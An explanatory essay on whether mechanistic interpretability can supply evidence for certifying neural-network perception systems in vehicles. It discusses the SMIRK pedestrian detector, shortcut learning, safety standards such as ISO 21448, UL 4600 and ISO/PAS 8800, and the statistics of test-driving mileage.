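# Can mechanistic interpretability support the certification of learned perception systems?

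## Learned perception, safety cases and the study of network internals

A learned perception system is a neural network, trained on examples, that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as where the pedestrians are. Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices increasingly build such networks into products that can injure people. Certification is the formal decision, required before such a product goes into use, that it meets stated safety requirements. Depending on the sector and the country, this decision falls to an authority, an independent assessor or the maker. The evidence for learned perception comes mostly from tests, but nobody can test a network in every situation it will encounter. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal representations and computations by which a trained network produces its outputs, might supply another kind of evidence.

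Engineers accept networks they cannot read because earlier methods performed much worse. Before deep learning, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), people designed by hand the visual cues that a program looked for. Networks now learn those cues from data, and the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, has fallen from 26% to less than 3%. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) attribute the common label "black box" to the size and abstraction of these models. They write that developers want to see inside the models to find faults, while regulators want to do so for auditing and certification.

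### A network that detects pedestrians

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency braking system that is unusually easy to inspect because its code, data and safety argument are all public. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle. A radar scans the road ahead. When it detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, the system passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which draws a box around any pedestrian. If a box appears and two further checks pass, the car brakes.

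The network is an off-the-shelf design with 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The team trained it from scratch on simulated images, each labelled with the true position of the pedestrian. After each batch of eight images, an algorithm adjusted the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's output was from the labels. The team stopped training after ten passes through the data. It then chose a confidence threshold, above which a box counts as a pedestrian, to keep false alarms below one per thousand images.

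Conventional safety-critical software starts from a specification against which an engineer can check the code. Learned perception systems have no written definition of a pedestrian, and it is hard to see what such a specification would contain. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head, and points out that this defines one unspecifiable concept in terms of four others. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) likewise treats an unambiguous definition of "pedestrian" as an open issue. The training data takes the place of a specification, and *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes it as an implicit specification with no precise mathematical form. One engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023)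 said that what the team had was "very different from the traditional understanding of the specification".

The SMIRK team could specify how well the network must perform. It has to identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres, miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres, and locate each one to within 50 centimetres. These targets don't specify what the network may rely on to meet them.

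### Right for the wrong reason

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not cause it, so a network that relies on it can fail on other data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the best-known example. Because they relied heavily on the background, networks that recognised cows on grassland failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and a network could label a green hillside with no animals as a flock of grazing sheep.

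Newer detectors also depend on context. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five of them, including a recent relative of SMIRK's network, by moving objects from everyday photographs onto other natural backgrounds while leaving the objects unchanged. The number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. Pasted images can look artificial, so the study also sorted objects in unaltered photographs by how strongly each kind of object is associated with the surrounding scene. In the fifth of cases with the least usual pairings, the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects than in the middle fifth. They also did somewhat worse on the most typical pairings than on the middle fifth, which would not be expected if familiar backgrounds simply made detection easier. For the most part, the detectors proposed no box at all for the objects they missed,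 and lowering the confidence threshold recovered only part of the loss. The study covers objects in general, not pedestrians in particular, and because it tests only behaviour, it shows that the detectors depend on context but does not locate the computation responsible.

A network could also learn a different shortcut from SMIRK's data. The development images contained three human figures and one other object, a cylinder. The images held back for verification contained three more human figures, plus cubes and pyramids. A network that drew a box around any upright thing with an irregular outline could do well on both sets, because every human figure in them has an irregular outline and no other object does. On a real road, such a network might make the car brake hard for a shrub and might miss a person in a long rain cape. Nobody has shown that SMIRK's network works this way, but good scores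 on those images would not rule it out. Borg and colleagues list the limited validity of simulated negative examples as the first lesson of their project.

### Safety cases

A developer who wants approval has to connect such test scores to a claim about safety. Developers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a University of York method that the SMIRK team followed, adds that the case should be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". A safety case contains claims, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence is enough to support the claims.

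The top claim in SMIRK is that the system brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team's hazard analysis found two ways this could fail. The car might miss a pedestrian, though the driver could still brake, or it might brake for nothing, which the driver would have no chance to counteract. The team turned each hazard into a requirement on the network, and the requirements into the numerical targets above. The supporting evidence consists of formal inspections of the requirements, checks on the data, results on the verification images, and 38 simulated road scenarios with randomly varied repeats. Engineers who had not helped build the model ran the verification. The complete safety case contains 34 separate documents and data sets, even though the system is meant only for a straightforward rural road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian on it.

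An assessor looks for weak points in this structure. Some checks concern the evidence itself, such as whether any verification image leaked into training. The harder ones concern the steps between evidence and claim. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* acknowledges that the relationship between a safety requirement on the vehicle and a detailed requirement on the network is not always obvious. SMIRK provides an example. Its tests count a box as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the area the two cover together. In one image, the network drew a box much too large around a real pedestrian. It scored 0.4 and was counted as a false alarm, although braking would have been right. An assessor should worry more about the opposite mismatch, a correct box drawn for a bad reason, which no overlap score can reveal.

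Standards for automated driving such as ISO 21448 (SOTIF) set high-level requirements for the safety case but, as Borg and colleagues note, leave it to the developer to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. This freedom is what would allow developers to include an analysis of the network's internals in the safety case.

### Activations, neurons and features

When a network processes an image, each layer computes a long list of numbers from the previous layer's list. These numbers are called activations, and each one is the output of a unit called a neuron. Researchers can inspect every activation, but interpreting them is difficult.

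Early researchers studied neurons one at a time, hoping to find one for wheels and another for faces. Some neurons did behave like that, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes many others that respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent legs, wheels and road signs. Legs could activate the first neuron, wheels the second, and signs both. The first neuron alone then can't distinguish legs from signs, but the pair can. This works only if legs and wheels seldom appear in the same patch of the image, since together they would activate both neurons, just as a sign does. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and neurons with mixed responses can also arise without it.

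If it is roughly right, we should look for patterns across many neurons. Here, a feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that stands for some property of the input, such as a wheel or a red light. A feature is often a direction in a space with one axis per neuron. The network's activations are a point in this space, and the more of the property there is in the image, the further the point lies along that direction.

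Mechanistic analysis is easy to confuse with heatmaps, which are older and far more common. A heatmap marks the pixels of the input image to which the output is most sensitive. It can expose a crude shortcut, for example when the highlighted area falls on the grass instead of the cow. It would not help with the irregular-outline problem, because the pedestrian's body would be highlighted whether the network was responding to a person or to a ragged shape. Barez and colleagues write that heatmaps show which parts of the input matter but not how the network represents and uses them, and some of the methods have turned out to be insensitive to the network's parameters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) places heatmaps in research into why a model made one particular decision, and mechanistic analysis in research into how it solves a whole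 class of problems. Certification has to cover the whole class, including cases that nobody has photographed.

### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. For the first step the standard tool at present is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In symbols,

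x ≈ Dz, with only a few entries of z non-zero.

Here x is the list of activations, each column of D is the direction of one feature, and z records how strongly each feature is present. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), x has 768 entries for each image patch and z has 8,192, so the dictionary holds more than ten times as many features as there are activation values. Training reduces both the gap between x and Dz and the average size of the entries in z. If training reduced only the gap, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every patch, and none of them would need to mean anything. A researcher then collects the images in which a given entry of z is largest and tries to say what they have in common.

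The difference between x and Dz, called the reconstruction error, is the part of the network's activity that the dictionary does not capture. One way to judge whether it matters is to replace x with Dz, run the rest of the network, and measure how much performance drops. The reconstruction error complicates a safety argument because a list of features may look complete even when the cue that causes a failure is in the error and has not been labelled.

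### Ablation and steering as tests of cause

Suppose a sparse autoencoder trained on SMIRK's detector revealed a feature that was active on irregular upright outlines. This alone would prove little, because the network might compute the feature but hardly use it.

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see how its output changes. The researcher sets the outline feature to zero, or to its average value, and runs the images again. If the boxes around pedestrians disappear while features for heads and legs are still active, the detector needed the outline feature. Steering means adding some amount of the feature's direction to the activations, for example when the network is processing a picture of a cube. If the network now draws a pedestrian box around the cube, the outline feature is enough to trigger a detection. Unlike a heatmap or a correlation, both interventions are experiments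 on causes. Ablation provides evidence about whether the feature is necessary, and steering about whether it is sufficient.

Barez and colleagues report that the groups of components researchers identify in this way typically account for only 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. Their survey deals mainly with language models, and they list transfer to other designs as an open problem. Networks also tend to have redundant routes to the same output, so an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the feature plays no part. This matters because developers would like to make claims such as "the detector does not rely on shortcut S".

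SMIRK has a separate detector whose bounding boxes testers can compare with ground truth, whereas an end-to-end driving model is a single network that maps sensor data directly to a planned path. If the network represents a pedestrian at all, it does so only as a pattern in its activations. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to a model of this type. The case for examining the network's internals is easier to make for such models because they have no intermediate perception output to score.

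The case for mechanistic analysis is harder to make for an ordinary detector. Anyone who already suspects the outline shortcut can test for it by photographing shrubs and counting the boxes the detector draws, which is less work than training a dictionary and easier to explain to an assessor. Barez and colleagues see the need for mechanistic analysis mainly where testing is insufficient, as with guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs, or proof that something is absent when tests can only confirm that it is present. Whether current methods can deliver either is a separate question, but an assessor should ask which claim in a safety case an internal finding could support that test results could not.

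## How SOTIF and UL 4600 treat hazards nobody has foreseen

A car can brake hard for a shrub even when its camera, computer and brakes all work and its code contains no mistake that a programmer could correct. ISO 26262, the main standard on the safety of electronics in cars, covers failed hardware and mistakes in design or code, and it assumes that the intended function is safe as long as nothing fails. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers cases where this assumption is wrong. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which it defines as "the absence of unreasonable risk due to a hazard caused by functional insufficiencies". The introduction mentions machine learning as a technology to which such hazards are particularly relevant.

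ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can treat the same event very differently. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that allows hands-off driving only on motorways. The perception system mistakes a similar road for the motorway next to it and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane. ISO 26262 gives this event its lowest rating, which requires nothing beyond ordinary quality management, because the driver remains responsible for the car. ISO 21448 calls for an assessment of residual risk, the risk that remains after the developers have taken all their safety measures, because the event could cause serious injury and the driver might not regain control in time.

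### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. It has no effect until it is activated by a triggering condition, which is a specific feature of the driving situation. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The inaccurate perception is the insufficiency, and whatever made the sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition.

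The hypothetical outline shortcut in SMIRK, the simulated braking system, fits this model. If the network relied on irregular outlines, that reliance would be the functional insufficiency, and a shrub beside the road would be the triggering condition. The false pedestrian box would be what ISO calls an output insufficiency, an error in one component that may or may not make the vehicle behave dangerously. A person in a rain cape would be another triggering condition for the same functional insufficiency.

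Testers tend to discover triggering conditions one at a time. They may learn about the shrub without learning about the cape, because a failed test doesn't reveal what the network was responding to. An analysis of the network's internals would start from the insufficiency instead. If it showed that the detector relies on outlines, engineers could list things with unusual outlines before a car met any of them. ISO would call such an insufficiency "potential" until someone established that it can contribute to dangerous behaviour.

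Some accidents need two insufficiencies at once. ISO describes a highway assistant that steers wrongly under one condition and has a driver-monitoring camera that fails under another. Harm follows only if both conditions occur while the driver is inattentive. Developers who have tested each condition separately may still not know about the combination.

### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether the system would behave dangerously in them. The table gives an example of each area for a pedestrian detector.

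| | The system behaves safely | The system behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers know the scenario** | Area 1: an adult crosses in daylight, and tests show that the detector finds them | Area 2: low sun hides a pedestrian, and tests have revealed this |
| **Developers do not know the scenario** | Area 4: a person on stilts, whom nobody has considered but the detector would find | Area 3: a person in a rain cape, whom nobody has considered and the detector would miss |

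Area 3 holds the unknown hazardous scenarios. Nobody can list them, since listing one would move it to area 2. Developers can only search for them and estimate the remaining risk from those they haven't found.

Under SOTIF, developers specify the function and its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it should work (clause 5). They identify hazards and decide how much residual risk is acceptable (clause 6), then look for potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions (clause 7). If the risk is too high, they can improve the system, restrict it to fewer conditions, hand control back to the driver or make misuse harder (clause 8). Each change alters the specification, so they repeat parts of the analysis. Next, they plan the tests (clause 9), evaluate the known scenarios (clause 10) and the unknown ones (clause 11), and decide whether to recommend release (clause 12).

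A finding about the network's internals would fit most naturally in clause 7, well before any argument about release. There it only has to point to something worth testing, which takes much less evidence than showing that the network is safe.

### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

An acceptance criterion defines the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO gives the example of one accident per X kilometres, with X taken from traffic statistics. A criterion can also be qualitative. Abbaspour and colleagues list the principles that developers commonly use: the new system should be at least as good as the existing one, its benefits should outweigh the risks it introduces, its risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, or it should add very little to the death rate people already face. The same car can meet one principle and fail another, because a system that is safer than the average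 driver might still carry risks that its maker could cheaply remove.

Developers cannot observe an accident rate before the cars are on the road, so they also need a validation target, which ISO defines as a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met". One of its examples is an endurance run of Y hours with no hazardous behaviour. ISO leaves both X and Y to the developer, and Y can become impractically large when the criterion is strict.

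Abbaspour and colleagues describe a process in which developers measure error rates in many test scenarios, estimate the resulting risk and compare it with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten a component requirement, for example by raising the required confidence from 0.80 to 0.85, and test again. This process works if the test scenarios resemble real driving conditions, but adjusting a threshold in response to scenarios in area 2 may not reduce the risk from those in area 3.

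### Evaluating known and unknown scenarios

The headings of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021 draft) assign clause 10 to area 2 and clause 11 to area 3. Under clause 10, developers verify sensing, planning and actuation separately, then verify the integrated system, and finally evaluate the residual risk from known hazardous scenarios. For a learned perception system, most of this work is testing on images and scenarios chosen because they seemed difficult.

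Clause 11 runs from page 50 to page 52 of a 181-page document, according to the published contents list. A developer who completes it must produce validation results for unknown hazardous scenarios and an evaluation of the residual risk. Since nobody can choose a test for a scenario nobody knows, the developer can expose the system to situations that were not selected for their known difficulty and observe what happens.

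ISO's introduction gives long-term vehicle tests, test-track driving and simulation as examples of validation. An informative annex, which offers guidance without adding requirements, gives more detail. In the 2021 draft, its topics include validating perception systems, sampling scenarios, an acceptable rate of false activations for emergency braking, and reducing the amount of validation testing. The last topic is relevant to internal analysis because knowledge of how a system works is one possible reason to test it less. Whether an assessor should accept that reason depends on how complete the knowledge is.

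The scope, definitions and clause headings of ISO 21448 do not require developers to examine a network's internals. Developers may do so, because ISO describes the document as a general argument framework with guidance. The bibliography cites an introduction to explaining black-box models, a survey of visual interpretability and a 2019 paper by Lapuschkin and colleagues on image classifiers that succeed by using shortcuts. These works are listed between references on driving policy and on communication between vehicles, which suggests that ISO cites them in annex D.2, on machine learning. That annex is also informative rather than normative.

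The 2022 edition added clause 13, which covers the period after release. Developers must decide what to observe in the field and have a process for evaluating and resolving the problems they find. An incident or near miss can then turn an unknown hazardous scenario that validation missed into a known one. ISO now lists the standard as "to be revised", so a later edition may treat machine learning differently.

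### UL 4600 and its prompts

UL 4600 approaches the same problem through the safety case. It sets the topics that the safety case must address but does not prescribe a design or a set of tests. The American standards organisation UL (2023) wrote it for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a braking aid for an attentive driver falls outside its main scope.

Many of these topics come as prompt elements, which are lists of things that could go wrong. The lists partly protect against unforeseen hazards, because they may include hazards that one team has not thought of but another has encountered. The scope includes a vehicle directed to park in a farm field among cows and hay bales, and a crowd that has spilled into the street at a fire. UL describes the lists as non-exhaustive and its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", so a developer who has covered every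 prompt has still not shown that nothing is missing.

A developer can't dismiss a difficult prompt by excluding the condition it covers from the operational design domain. In UL 4600's example, a company may decide that its vehicles will not operate in snow, but snow can fall during a trip that began in clear weather. The developer then has to argue in the safety case that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane, and that such stops will be rare enough for the added risk to be acceptable. ISO 21448 also allows developers to restrict a function, but UL 4600 is unusually explicit that the restriction needs its own argument.

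The part of UL 4600's scope most relevant to learned perception covers the effects of "potentially inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete, or biased data", including training data, test data and reports from the field. SMIRK's few non-human objects, all with smooth or straight edges, are an example of incomplete data. A developer following the standard would have to argue that the risk is acceptable despite this gap. They could collect pictures of shrubs or try to show that the network doesn't depend on outlines.

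UL's statement of scope allows developers to combine different kinds of argument and to take credit for work done under ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. Although it does not mention interpretability, developers can therefore use an analysis of a model's internals as evidence if they can explain which claim it supports.

ULSE's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) describes how Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a member of the standard's technical committee, illustrated the goal-based approach with a brief safety case for avoiding pedestrians. The vehicle would "maneuver around detected pedestrians" or stop if it could not. This argument covers only the pedestrians the vehicle detects. A full safety case would need another branch to show that the vehicle detects the pedestrians who are there, and test scores, and possibly an internal analysis,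 belong in that branch.

UL 4600 also calls for an independent assessment of the safety case. The assessor doesn't have to be a public authority or an outside company, but must be sufficiently independent of the people who built the system. This is a practical difficulty for evidence drawn from a network's internals, because few safety assessors have the expertise to check someone's interpretation of 8,000 features, whereas rerunning a test on a set of images takes little special knowledge.

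### Safety performance indicators

No safety case written before release can be right about everything, so UL 4600 requires developers to keep checking it in operation, using safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold. Unlike an ordinary performance statistic, it is tied to a particular claim in the safety case, and crossing the threshold means that the claim may be false.

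SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians within 50 metres could become an indicator if the system were used on the road. Images from real streets aren't labelled, so the developers would need another way to know that a pedestrian was present, such as radar or a clearer image taken a moment later. If the system missed more than 7% of pedestrians within that range, the claim about detection would no longer hold, even if every driver had braked in time.

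*DRSPI* (Diaz and Woon, 2022) proposes attaching indicators to detailed claims low in the argument, so that a violation shows up before a crash. It also proposes that the vehicle calculate some indicators while driving and treat a violation as a sign that it has entered a situation nobody foresaw. The vehicle could then adjust its behaviour to bring the indicator back within limits. The paper includes an example application, but the proposal's value depends on whether unforeseen situations change the chosen indicators, and a detector that confidently misses a person in a rain cape might not change any of them.

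Developers also can't monitor a claim until they have written it down. Few would attach an indicator to the claim "the detector does not rely on outlines" unless they already suspected that it did. Analyzing the detector's internals could help them identify claims they had assumed without stating.

UL 4600 covers the whole life of the vehicle, including field data, updates and changes in the environment such as new types of object on the road. Surprises in the field are therefore evidence about the safety case as well as faults to repair. One unexpected object might be bad luck, but if they kept appearing, that would suggest the original hazard analysis missed a great deal, and their rate allows a rough estimate of how many remain.

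The current edition of UL 4600 is the third, dated 17 March 2023, which added autonomous trucks to the scope. ULSE published the first in April 2020 and the second in March 2022. Work on a revision continues. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a meeting notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, reports that the technical committee was due to discuss proposals on 23 April 2026, including an annex with an example safety case. Developers will probably borrow from an official example, so the evidence it uses for perception could have more influence than its informal status suggests.

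### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

Neither standard gives detailed instructions for a neural network. In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, to help fill this gap. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard. This one extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It adds a lifecycle for their development, a method for deriving their safety requirements, rules for managing data, and a model of how errors arise. The older standards still cover hazard analysis for the vehicle as a whole.

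ISO says of the specification that, because applications vary so much and the technology changes so fast, "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would guarantee an acceptably low residual risk, so developers have to construct an argument for each project. ISO adds that the specification concentrates on machine learning in general and does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

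Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) report in *Output Type Before Quality* that annex D of ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property of AI systems, meaning one that a developer can use in arguing for safety. The two-page annex is informative, so a developer can conform to the standard without producing any explanation.

Annex G, also informative, offers measures for design and development. In the final draft, which ISO circulated in August 2024, the annex includes the headings "Verifying feature selection", "Attention or saliency maps" and "Interpretable latent features". Saliency maps are the heatmaps described earlier. Latent features are properties that a network represents internally, so the last heading comes closer to mechanistic interpretability than anything else in these standards. The section under it shares a page with the start of three other topics,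 so it can be a few paragraphs long at most. ISO placed it among safety measures for training, which may mean that ISO had in mind networks designed to have interpretable features more than the analysis of a network after training.

The mandatory text gives a stronger reason to look inside a network, although it doesn't mention doing so. According to the summary in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), verification must provide evidence that the system meets its safety requirements and "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". A shortcut is an unintended property. ISO doesn't specify how to gain this confidence, and ordinary tests are badly suited to showing that something is absent. Developers must also report the AI system's known insufficiencies, and the kinds of input they affect, to the team responsible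 for the whole vehicle.

### A worked example with stop signs

Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote the use case for BSI, the British standards body. It follows a stop-sign detector through one round of the ISO/PAS 8800 process. The vehicle-level analysis limits the number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The team uses this limit to derive requirements for the network, which must detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of the frames that contain one and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. The network must also report no sign in more than 99% of the frames without one.

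The team then translates these requirements into a single score, mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false alarms and the accuracy of the boxes. The detector must score at least 0.90 across specified levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

The data are about 52,000 images of German road signs in 43 classes. The detector is for British roads, so the team removes signs that Britain doesn't use. It finds too few images with heavy rain, so it creates synthetic ones. It trains many candidate networks, starting from one built for an autonomous truck, and picks the one with the best balance between misses and false alarms. People outside the development team assemble the verification images. A tool called DeepCert, which combines tests with formal verification, shows that the chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5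 on the tool's scale.

The work is careful and its safety argument is easy to follow, but all of the evidence concerns behaviour under conditions the team thought to list. Hawkins doesn't use any explanation method, not even a heatmap, and the example doesn't show how the team would establish that the network has no unintended properties.

This could matter for the German images, which still show German streets after the foreign signs are removed. Germans drive on the right and usually put their signs on that side, while most British signs are on the left. A network might learn to expect a stop sign on the right of the road and do worse in Britain. Verification images from German roads would not reveal this, even if independent people chose them. Hawkins reports no such shortcut, and a tester who thought of it could check for it by mirroring the scenes.

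The 95% requirement has a related weakness, which is that it doesn't limit how misses are distributed across signs. A detector could meet it by missing each sign in one frame out of twenty, which would hardly matter because the car sees every sign many times. But a detector could also meet it while missing one sign in twenty in every frame where that sign appears, and the car would then drive through the junction. Random errors tend to produce the first pattern and shortcuts the second. Counting misses per sign as well as per frame would distinguish the two patterns without requiring access to the detector's internals.

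*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 at the same step. The specification assumes that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, existing standards do not achieve this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. Abbaspour and colleagues' proof-of-concept requirement for a motorway detector illustrates the difficulty. The detector must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, it would make 180,000 classifications in that time, and 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors. Unless later processing removes nearly all of these errors, a detector could meet the accuracy target and still far exceed the limit of one false classification.

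Internal analysis can't fix this step, because knowing that a detector relies on legs and heads isn't enough to work out how many pedestrians it will miss per million kilometres.

### Do the standards ask for causal evidence?

Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that although the standards name no explanation method, they require more of explanations than this omission suggests. They point to the error model in ISO/PAS 8800, in which "the AI triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency". This causes an AI error, which can spread through the system and lead to dangerous behaviour. The mandatory safety analysis must identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies in this chain. The most popular explanation method for automated driving produces a ranked list of influential inputs, which does not show how one leads to another.

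Researchers derived 19 criteria from four documents, including ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and used them to score six kinds of explanation method solely on the form of their output. For hazard identification, structural causal models scored eight out of eight, while the best non-causal method scored three. A structural causal model is a diagram of arrows from causes to effects, with an estimated strength for each arrow. Causal methods also scored much higher than non-causal ones for data management and incident investigation, but not for the other four stages of development and operation.

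These results depend on how one reads the standards. The team took "causal" to mean that the evidence must show what happens when someone intervenes, and it acknowledges that other readings would favour no particular method. It also did the scoring itself. The team writes that the standards "describe required outcomes without prescribing methods", so the 19 criteria are best read as an interpretation that an assessor might adopt, not as additional ISO requirements.

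If an assessor did adopt them, mechanistic analysis would have an advantage over heatmaps. The six methods do not include sparse autoencoders or ablation, but ablation could establish one part of the chain by linking a feature inside the network to the output. A developer would still need tests with real or altered images to link the shrub on the road to the feature.

The team's own trial shows that an explanation can have exactly the structure an assessor wants and still be wrong. The team applied seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog and changes in brightness, to 1,996 real driving clips and fitted a causal model to the results. The model traced a path to the vehicle's trajectory for only three of the seven, although a plain comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips found an effect for all of them. When the team tried to identify the cause of a failure from signals further along in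 the system, it was right 30.4% of the time, while always guessing the most common cause would have been right 30.8% of the time.

ISO moved ISO/PAS 8800 to the "to be revised" stage on 10 February 2026, so its wording may soon change. A companion document, ISO/TS 5083, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems as a whole. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) recommend using ISO/TS 5083 for risk criteria and validation metrics, and UL 4600 for the structure of claims and evidence. Their summary of ISO/TS 5083 doesn't mention interpretability. However, annex B of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, so developers could include internal analysis on that basis, again as an option.

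### Who approves a vehicle

Conforming to these documents does not authorize anyone to sell a car. Conformity is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and UL 4600 explicitly excludes from its scope government regulations, liability and the level of risk that society should accept. The audience for a safety case therefore depends on the country.

In the United States, makers certify that their own vehicles comply with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues. NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale, but it can test vehicles, investigate defects and order recalls. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are not among the federal standards. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless vehicles. Under this system, an internal analysis has to convince the maker's own safety staff first, and outsiders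 may examine it closely only after a crash.

Under the European Union's type approval system, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it, and the approval then holds across the Union. The authority usually relies on a technical service, an accredited organisation that carries out tests and inspections. For fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 adds an audit of the maker's safety management and an assessment of its safety documentation. Someone outside the company therefore reviews the evidence before release, and could ask what supports a claim about the network's internals.

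WP.29, the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules, has been preparing global rules for automated driving systems. It drafted one version for countries that use type approval and another that also suits self-certification, and planned to adopt them in June 2026. UN regulations take effect some months after adoption. The one on automated lane keeping, for example, passed in June 2020 and came into force in January 2021. On the same schedule, the new rules would apply from about January 2027, though a developer should check the UN's register before relying on that date. The drafts combine a safety case with an audit of the maker's safety management, physical tests and reporting once vehicles are on the road. They don't prescribe a perception technology or a way of explaining one, so the authority would see an analysis of the system's internals only if the maker chose to include it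 in the safety case.

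## What test driving can show about rare failures

The most direct evidence that a car is safe is a long record of driving without serious harm. The rarer the harm, the longer the record has to be. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so even a dangerous car could travel very far before causing a death. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel before a clean record was meaningful evidence of safety.

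### Miles without a failure

Let p be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile, and suppose that each mile is independent of the others. The probability of n miles in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For 95% confidence, a tester chooses n so that a car with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p.

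If p is 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same formula can convert an acceptable accident rate into a SOTIF validation target.

The 95% means that a car as deadly as the average driver would pass the test only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a car that passed is safe. Calculating that probability would take a Bayesian estimate, which starts from how safe the car seemed before the test.

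One death during the test raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second raises it to nearly 580 million. Cars that are safer than human drivers can also easily fail the test. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance.

Measuring a death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Their method for comparing cars with people implies that it would take roughly 5 billion miles to show that a car is safer than human drivers if its true death rate is 20% below theirs. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles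 without one would be enough to show that a car's injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

### What the fleet records settle

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of it, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. In March, Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so it has almost certainly passed 275 million since. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman had estimated that, at 50,000 paid rides a week, the company would need about 20 years without a single death to match the average driver. By September 2026, Waymo was giving about 357,000 paid rides a week in California alone, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

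Passing 275 million miles doesn't show that Waymo meets the benchmark for deaths. The formula applies only if no deaths occurred in those miles, and Waymo doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries. The company says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. The benchmark is also a poor match, because 1.09 is an average over all American roads and vehicles, whereas Waymo's published comparison covers city streets but not freeways.

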